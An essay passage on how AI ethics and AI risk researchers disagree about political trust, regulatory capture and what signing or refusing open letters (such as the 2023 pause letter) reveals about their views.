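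People who want the same law can therefore still genuinely disagree about political trust, and that disagreement is hard to reduce. In late February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the US military unrestricted access to it, as Bender, Hanna and Muldowney reported in their newsletter. A future-focused researcher might take this as proof that Anthropic will give up money for a principle, but the newsletter was titled *Let's Be Evil: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War*.

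Both sides have a reason to study regulatory capture. Stix and Maas list it among the topics the two sides share, because anyone who wants a law to work, whatever the danger, needs to know how companies might weaken it. Bender could join a study of which past rules an industry had managed to rewrite without taking superintelligence seriously. The study might also give future-focused researchers grounds to share some of the distrust.

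### Signing and refusing as tactics

A signature on an open letter is poor evidence of how likely the signer thinks extinction is. Marcus signed the pause letter in 2023, though he called it imperfect, and in 2026 told his readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. He supported slowing down because of other harms he expected. The four researchers who wrote the reply refused to support the letter, even though it contained several of their own recommendations, because they thought its language about digital minds would do more harm than the recommendations would do good. Hoes and Gilardi later found little sign that such language distracts ordinary readers, but the critics were at least as concerned about its effect on politicians.

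Silence is even harder to interpret than an open refusal, since a researcher who doesn't sign a letter may fear an employer's reaction or may never have opened the email. Actions that involve personal risk or sacrifice are more informative, as when Gebru kept her name on a paper or Hinton left Google. Both actions showed that the person was sincere, but not that their views on AI were correct.

How groups respond to amendments would reveal more about their disagreements than whether they sign. Suppose present-focused groups stay out of a campaign for a law on advanced AI, and the drafters then add strong rules on discrimination and liability. If the groups join, the first draft had left out what they cared about most. If they still refuse but say they have no objection to the new text, they probably don't want to be associated with the campaign's other supporters.
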